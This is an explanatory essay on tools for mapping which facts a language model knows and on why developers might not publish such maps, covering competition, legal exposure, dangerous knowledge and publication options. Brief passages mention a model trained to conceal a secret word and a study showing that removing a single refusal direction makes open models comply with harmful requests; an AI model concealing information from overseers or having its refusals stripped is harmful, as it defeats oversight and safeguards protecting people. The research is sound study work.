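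A related tool, the activation oracle, is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's hidden states. The most direct attempt to find factual errors with one was a single informal test in *Activation Oracles* (2025). Qwen3-8B gave 14 details about the film *Her*, three of them wrong. The oracle flagged three details as doubtful, two of which were wrong. Asking Qwen follow-up questions about its own statements worked about as well, so the researchers did not pursue the oracle approach. An oracle's stated confidence may not help either, since *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) found that some oracles' stated confidence did not reflect the uncertainty in their hidden states.

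### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens produces a list of words instead of a description. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, built it by measuring how a small change to the hidden state at one layer affects the final hidden states at the same token and later ones. They averaged this effect over 1,000 prompts to get one matrix J for each layer. Multiplying a hidden state h by J gives an estimate of its usual contribution to the final layer, which the model's own output step converts into word scores:

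lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J h))

Here W is the matrix that turns final hidden states into a score for each token, norm rescales the result, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities. The words at the top of the list are ones the hidden state makes the model more likely to say, now or later.

When Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport, "Soccer" ranked high in the lens's output just before the model named it. Replacing the soccer direction with the rugby direction made the model answer "Rugby". Researchers can therefore use the lens to read and change what a model is about to report.

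If words such as "unknown" or "unsure" rose in the lens when a model read an unfamiliar name, the model could put the signal into words. Their absence would be harder to interpret, because a model could use a familiarity signal without any word for it showing up. In one experiment, Sonnet 4.5 continued a passage in the past tense although "past" never appeared among the top words. The word appeared only when the researchers asked when the events took place. The directions that make up the lens typically account for less than 10% of the variance in hidden states, and each stands for a single token. The lens is also mostly unreadable in the first third of the layers. The best entity features in Gemma 2 2B peaked about a third of the way through the layers, so part of the lookup may happen too early for the lens to show it.

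In *U-Space*, Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) come closest to using the lens on knowledge limits. They chose words that express doubt or certainty, used the lens to turn them into directions, and subtracted the certainty directions from the doubt directions. Without using graded answers, they got four directions, for ambiguity, missing information, conflicting evidence and general uncertainty. They measured how far the hidden state pointed along these directions at the end of a model's reasoning, and multiplied the result by the average entropy of the model's output.

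Across three open reasoning models and four question sets, including TriviaQA, this score predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.71. Entropy alone reached 0.67, and reasoning length reached 0.69. Among answers of similar length, the combined score still reached 0.69, while length fell nearly to chance (0.52). Steering along the directions could make a model hesitate even on simple questions. The directions therefore add predictive information beyond entropy and influence behavior. But three of the four question sets test reasoning or specialist expertise, and Braun and colleagues did not sort the questions by what each model had stored. Their score concerns doubt about a finished answer, which may have causes other than a missing fact.

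*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) used the lens to study a related question, whether a model internally rejected false statements it had been given, by counting words related to falsity. None of this work has mapped the boundary, but the lens is improving. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version that sorts hidden states into clusters, fits a matrix to each, and gives little weight to clusters that produce noisy results. This version showed the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably than the original lens and can directly replace it.

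### Cost and upkeep

With 1,000 subjects, 20 relations, 10 languages and 5 periods, the grid has a million cells, although some will be empty because not every relation applies to every subject (an enzyme, for example, has no birthplace). Asking one question per cell in four wordings, with ten answers to each wording, would require 40 million answers. Using three levels of difficulty would raise that to 120 million.

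A probe saves most of this work. A tester could question the model on 10,000 cells, which takes 400,000 answers, and then apply the probe to the other 990,000 questions, which takes one pass through each question and no generated answers. The saving depends on how well the probe transfers between subjects, however, and many signals seem to be specific to one subject area. If each of 100 subject areas needed its own probe, and 160 graded questions were enough for each, as they were for trivia in Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' work, the total would be 16,000 questions and 640,000 answers. Testing on held-out areas would add more. For obscure subjects, finding a trustworthy source to grade against could take more work than running the model.

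The newer reading tools differ greatly in how much computation they need. An engineer's analysis on the forum LessWrong, *Anthropic's J Lens*, found that monitoring with the Jacobian lens adds almost no computation to text generation if the list of words is short. A natural language autoencoder has to write a description for every hidden state it reads, which takes too much computation to do for every token of a long transcript. Bazzani and Mossing reduced the computation by averaging hidden states over a stretch of text before describing them. This also improved detection of invented values, until the stretch became longer than the invention. Someone mapping the boundary could reserve these descriptions for cells where the probe's prediction and the model's answers disagree.

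Further training can make a map out of date. It can add facts, and in experiments by Dimakopoulos and colleagues it also damaged recall of facts the model already had. Both the labels and the probe's threshold may then be wrong. A developer could re-ask a fixed sample of questions after each round of training, check whether the old probe still predicts the results, and remap only the regions where it fails.

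Mapping a fine-tuned model might not require rebuilding every tool. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* notes that training a new verbalizer for each fine-tuned copy of a model would cost more than the audit itself. But *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found largely positive evidence, across four models, that verbalizers still work on fine-tuned versions. Some of those tests measured whether a verbalizer could recover a secret word that a model had learned to conceal. A verbalizer could pass that test on a retrained model even if an earlier map of what the model can answer were badly out of date.

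## Why might a developer not publish such a map?

Developers publish some information about their models' factual errors, mostly in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. They usually give scores for whole sets of questions, based on the model's answers rather than its hidden states. A reader can't tell from such scores which subjects, relations, languages and periods the model knows well.

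### What developers disclose

Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from earlier in 2026, gives a fairly detailed account of how the company tested the model's knowledge. Anthropic asked the model obscure questions from three sets, without web access, and graded each response as correct, incorrect or uncertain. One set, AA-Omniscience, covers 42 topics. The net score for each set was the number of correct answers minus the number of incorrect ones. Mythos Preview had the highest net scores of the Claude models, which Anthropic interprets as a sign of better calibration.

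However, a net score can also rise because a model knows more. The table shows two invented models that each received 100 questions.

| | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Net score | Wrong answers as a share of all failures to answer correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 30 | 10 | 30 | 75% |
| Model B | 40 | 10 | 50 | 30 | 17% |

Model A gets more answers right and model B is much better at abstaining, but their net scores are equal. The rule also deducts only one point for a wrong answer, so guessing raises the expected score whenever the guess is more likely to be right than wrong.

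The last column is the hallucination rate used by the testing company Artificial Analysis, and it can rank models very differently than accuracy does. According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Claude Fable 5 came first for recall on AA-Omniscience but 15th for avoiding wrong answers. Vice described a similar result for Gemini 3 Flash, an older Google model, which had the highest accuracy of any model tested at the time but made up an answer in 91% of the cases where it didn't know.

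Some of Anthropic's other tests cover small parts of a map. It tested recall across languages with questions based on Wikipedia articles that had existed in only one of 12 languages, asking each question in all 12. It also tested false premises by asking whether an invented concept exists and, separately, how people apply it. A model that answers that the concept doesn't exist, but treats it as real when answering the second question, has relevant information and fails to use it. Mythos Preview was the most consistent of the Claude models on this test.

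Anthropic's November 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.2 has a section on honesty and another on "white-box" analysis, the study of a model's internal workings. The outline in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) places the white-box section under the alignment assessment, alongside sections on the model's behavior during training and its awareness of being graded.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains less about factual errors. Its section on hallucinations describes one test, which uses conversations that ChatGPT users had flagged as containing a factual error. OpenAI measured how often Astra made any error and how often it repeated the flagged one. Astra did substantially better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on both measures. The section doesn't count abstentions, so a reader can't tell whether Astra made fewer errors because it knew more or because it declined to answer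 more often.

OpenAI's published figures have also changed without much explanation. Forlini (2026) reported in Fortune, in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, that the launch announcement first gave Astra a hallucination rate of 4.2%, then 2% later that day, and 4.2% again by the next day. OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact version of the model and the test setup. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, pointed out that the system card did not give the number of test items.

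Google's disclosures are scattered. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* model card lists no known limitations itself and only refers readers to the card for an earlier model. Mashable's *Google won’t say how often Gemini 3.5 Flash hallucinates* (2026) criticized the card for not mentioning hallucinations, and a spokesperson replied that Google would publish more safety results with the rest of the series. Elsewhere, Google DeepMind (2025) reported in December 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on SimpleQA Verified, a set of short factual questions, was 72.1%, up from 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

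The first 90 pages of Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) deal mainly with misuse and loss of control and have no heading for factual errors. This omission means little, because we would not expect a report on severe risks to give a hallucination rate.

These disclosures contain no evidence that a developer has made such a map and withheld it. The absence of a published map doesn't show whether one exists, because outsiders couldn't distinguish a developer that kept its map confidential from one that had never made one.

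### Possible reasons

The table lists reasons a developer might not publish a map and shows how well each is documented as an influence on publication. The documented cases all concern other kinds of research, so none shows why a knowledge map is missing.

| Possible reason | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Nobody has made the map | Inferred from research priorities and cost |
| The results were null or minor | Documented for Anthropic (minor results) and for research in general (null results) |
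| Staff moved on to other work | Documented for research in general |
| The map would help competitors | Documented for OpenAI, reported for Google DeepMind |
| The map would create legal risk | Inferred from court cases and complaints |
| The map would reveal dangerous knowledge | Documented for OpenAI in general terms |
| Readers would mistake the map for a guarantee | Inferred from how readers use published scores |

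The most likely explanation is that no developer has made a detailed map. Making one would take a lot of work, and neither Anthropic's nor Google DeepMind's interpretability team lists it among its priorities. Developers surely have more detailed internal test results than they publish, but a table of scores by subject would only be a starting point for a map.

Parts of a map might also exist as experiments that nobody wrote up. In the introduction to their October 2026 updates, Anthropic's interpretability researchers say that some of the results are minor points they are unlikely to write a paper about. They ask readers to treat the results like preliminary experiments a colleague describes at a lab meeting. Ayonrinde and Lindsey published their improved Jacobian lens as one of these informal updates, with code and a demonstration. A weak result about chemistry questions, for example, might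 not appear even there.

Good evidence from outside AI shows that null results often go unreported. *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences* (Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits, 2014) followed 221 survey experiments that had all passed the same competitive review before they began. Researchers were 60 percentage points more likely to write up strong results than null ones. Of 26 researchers who explained why they had not written up a null result, 15 thought it had no chance of publication and nine had turned to other projects. These were social scientists, so the figures don't carry over directly to AI companies, but a company researcher whose probe fails on half the subjects in a grid has similar reasons not to write up the result.

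### Competition

OpenAI left details of GPT-4's size, training data and training method out of its 2023 technical report on the model, citing "the competitive landscape" and safety. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported, based on interviews with current and former researchers, that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI and made its internal review stricter. Some of them said it had become harder to publish results that made Google's Gemini models look bad.

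Anthropic's 2023 *Core Views on AI Safety* said the company generally doesn't publish research aimed at making AI systems more capable, because it doesn't want to speed up progress in capabilities. Anthropic does publish safety research, but work on knowledge limits could fall into either category, because teaching a model to abstain when it doesn't know the answer makes it both safer to rely on and a better product.

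A competitor could use a published map to copy the method for finding and training a signal. It could also learn which gaps to check in its own model, since different models often fail on the same factual questions. If the competitor were training its model on the mapped model's answers, which is called distillation, the map would show which answers were reliable enough to copy.

These advantages are easy to exaggerate. Anyone with access to a chat model can ask it thousands of questions and grade the answers, so a competitor could reconstruct much of the behavioral part of a map. Only the developer of a closed model can read its hidden states, but a probe trained on them would be of little direct use on a different model. The method for making the map would help a competitor more than the finished map, and developers have already published many methods of this kind.

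Embarrassment might deter developers more than imitation does. A developer that lists the subjects where its model makes things up gives critics and competitors material to use against it, when its rivals haven't published the same about their own models. In the Mashable article, the AI researcher Gary Marcus guessed that Google had omitted hallucination rates because they weren't impressive. Google hasn't confirmed this, and it may have left them out because it planned to publish more results later.

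### Legal exposure

A map could create legal risk by revealing what was in the training data. In November 2025, a Munich court ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, a German society that represents songwriters. The court found that OpenAI's models had memorized song lyrics, and that storing them in the weights was itself copying. By that reasoning, a map showing which texts a model can recite would identify possible copyright infringements.

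A map of facts is less risky, because copyright protects how an author expresses a fact but not the fact itself. Knowing that a model can give the length of a river tells you almost nothing about which texts it was trained on. But some facts appear in only one place. If a model can reliably answer questions about the minor characters in an obscure novel, it probably learned about them from the novel or from a text closely based on it. The risk grows if the developer also searches the model's training text for each fact, as Ye and colleagues did with OLMo 2, because the map then becomes a partial index of that text.

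Developers already disclose little about their training data. For the Foundation Model Transparency Index, researchers at Stanford and other universities ask each company to name its five largest data sources. In Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, the index gives Google a point for naming its web crawlers, though their names don't reveal which works they collected.

A map could also show that a developer knew about particular errors. In 2023, the American radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that he had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because the company had warned users that ChatGPT can be wrong. The court also declined to treat a general awareness of mistakes as fault. A future claimant might have a better case if the developer had a map showing that its model invents criminal accusations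 about people with a certain kind of name.

A developer might also hesitate to publish a map because European privacy law requires personal data to be accurate, even when the facts are harmless. In April 2024, the Austrian campaign group noyb filed a complaint because ChatGPT gave the wrong date of birth for a public figure. According to noyb, OpenAI said it could not correct the date. A map showing that a model is unreliable on millions of people's birthdays would document the same problem on a large scale.

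Keeping a map unpublished would give only limited protection, because a court or regulator can order a company to hand over internal documents. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise against making the map at all. Publishing the map could also help a developer. If general warnings counted in OpenAI's favor in the Walters case, a specific warning that the model is unreliable about the subject in question might count for more. No court has yet ruled on how a knowledge map would affect liability, so all of this is inference.

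### Dangerous knowledge

A map that covered weapons chemistry or virus engineering could help someone misuse a model. Such a person often can't tell a correct instruction from an invented one, and the map would show them which topics the model answers reliably. A government or criminal group could also use the map to see what it would need to learn from other sources. OpenAI cited safety as well as competition when it withheld details of GPT-4, although it didn't mention this danger.

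In July 2023, leading AI companies made voluntary commitments at the White House that distinguish dangerous capabilities from ordinary limitations. They agreed to publish reports on significant new models, including limits in performance that affect which uses are appropriate. They also agreed to report evaluations of dangerous capabilities, but only as far as disclosure was responsible. A map of what a model knows about rivers, judges and films falls under the first commitment, so concern about dangerous capabilities justifies leaving some cells out of the map but not withholding all of it.

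Researchers have debated the broader question of whether to publish interpretability findings at all. In *Should We Publish Mechanistic Interpretability Research?* (2023), Hobbhahn and Chan discuss the worry that understanding networks better could speed up the development of more capable ones. They recommend deciding case by case. In their view, researchers should first show work that has a high potential to advance capabilities to a few trusted people, and make other work public.

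Findings about internal directions can also be misused. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) showed that removing one direction from the hidden states of open chat models made them comply with harmful requests. Removing a direction for "I can't answer" seems less dangerous, because the model then invents answers, which don't give a malicious user any information the model lacked. This could still make the model more useful for producing plausible misinformation, although a user can already ask a model to invent text.

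### A partial map taken for a guarantee

Users might treat every answer inside a published boundary as true, but some would still be wrong, often because the model had learned strong but misleading associations. A user who saw "inside the boundary" beside a wrong answer might check it less carefully than an unlabeled one. The harm would be greatest where the map was wrong about a medical or legal question.

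People already misread simpler figures. After Gemini 3 Pro scored 68.8% and 83.8% on two Google benchmarks, Mashable warned that answers from Gemini and Google's AI search might be accurate only that often. But benchmark questions need not resemble what people ask a search engine. Vice had to explain that a 91% hallucination rate did not mean that 91% of answers were wrong. OpenAI warns in the Astra card that its test deliberately uses conversations prone to errors, so the absolute rates should be much higher than in ordinary use.

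This calls for publishing error rates and the date of the last check with the map. It is a poor reason to publish nothing, because users without a map still have to decide which answers to trust, and often can judge only by how fluent an answer is.

### The case for publishing

Outside researchers can correct a published finding. Ferrando and colleagues used open models and publicly available autoencoders, so Che and Li could later retest the features and find them less influential than they had seemed. If the original work had used a closed model and private autoencoders, the stronger interpretation might not have been corrected. Similarly, Forlini could trace changes to the hallucination rate in OpenAI's announcement because the Internet Archive had saved several versions of it.

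Publication would also help users directly. A lawyer who knew that a model often invents decisions from a particular court could check every citation from that court. Klaudia Jaźwińska of the Tow Center for Digital Journalism argued in the Mashable article that users are entitled to information about such limits, especially when they haven't chosen to use AI. Someone using a search engine, for example, may get an AI-generated answer without asking for one.

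Researchers have reasons to publish, since papers bring scientific credit and help companies recruit. Anthropic's researchers described the abstention circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku, including a case where it led to a false answer. Google DeepMind's interpretability team published its disappointing results with sparse autoencoders. Given these examples, neither company probably has a general policy of hiding findings about knowledge limits. But they might still withhold a detailed list of a current product's errors, which would be more commercially sensitive than a paper about a mechanism.

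The White House commitments were also voluntary, and a phrase such as "significant limitations" lets a developer decide how much detail to give. Fortune (2025) reported that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, which critics considered a violation of those commitments and of a later international pledge.

### Publishing part of a map

A developer could publish only part of the map. The simplest step would be to report correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately for each broad subject and language, with the number of questions behind each figure. This would distinguish models A and B in the first table, which a net score can't do. It would reveal no hidden states and little about the training data. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, told Fortune that companies should also explain what changed in a test whenever they revise a published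 score.

A developer could publish less detail on riskier topics. It might break down results for local history by country and decade, give a single figure for organic chemistry, and omit the most dangerous topics. California's 2025 law on frontier AI offers a precedent for such omissions. It allows developers to redact the safety documents they must publish, for example to protect trade secrets or public safety, but requires them to describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns permit.

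Outside auditors, who already test models for dangerous capabilities, could check the rest. Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon has sections on independent external testing for biological and cyber risks, among others, and Mowshowitz's outline of the Mythos 5.2 card includes work by the research group METR and the UK's AI Security Institute. Auditors could test factual knowledge in the same way, with less risk because most of the questions would be harmless.

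An auditor wouldn't need the whole map. Suppose a developer claims that its model correctly answers 90% of the questions its map places inside the boundary. The auditor writes new questions, asks the developer to label each one before seeing the model's answers, and keeps the first 400 labeled as inside. If the claim is true, the model should get about 360 right, with a standard deviation of

√(400 × 0.9 × 0.1) = 6

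A result of 340 would be more than three standard deviations too low, which would be strong evidence against the claim. The developer would see the questions when labeling them and could train its next model on them, so each audit would need new questions. The auditor would also have to choose the subjects, because the developer could otherwise pick the ones where it trusted the map most.
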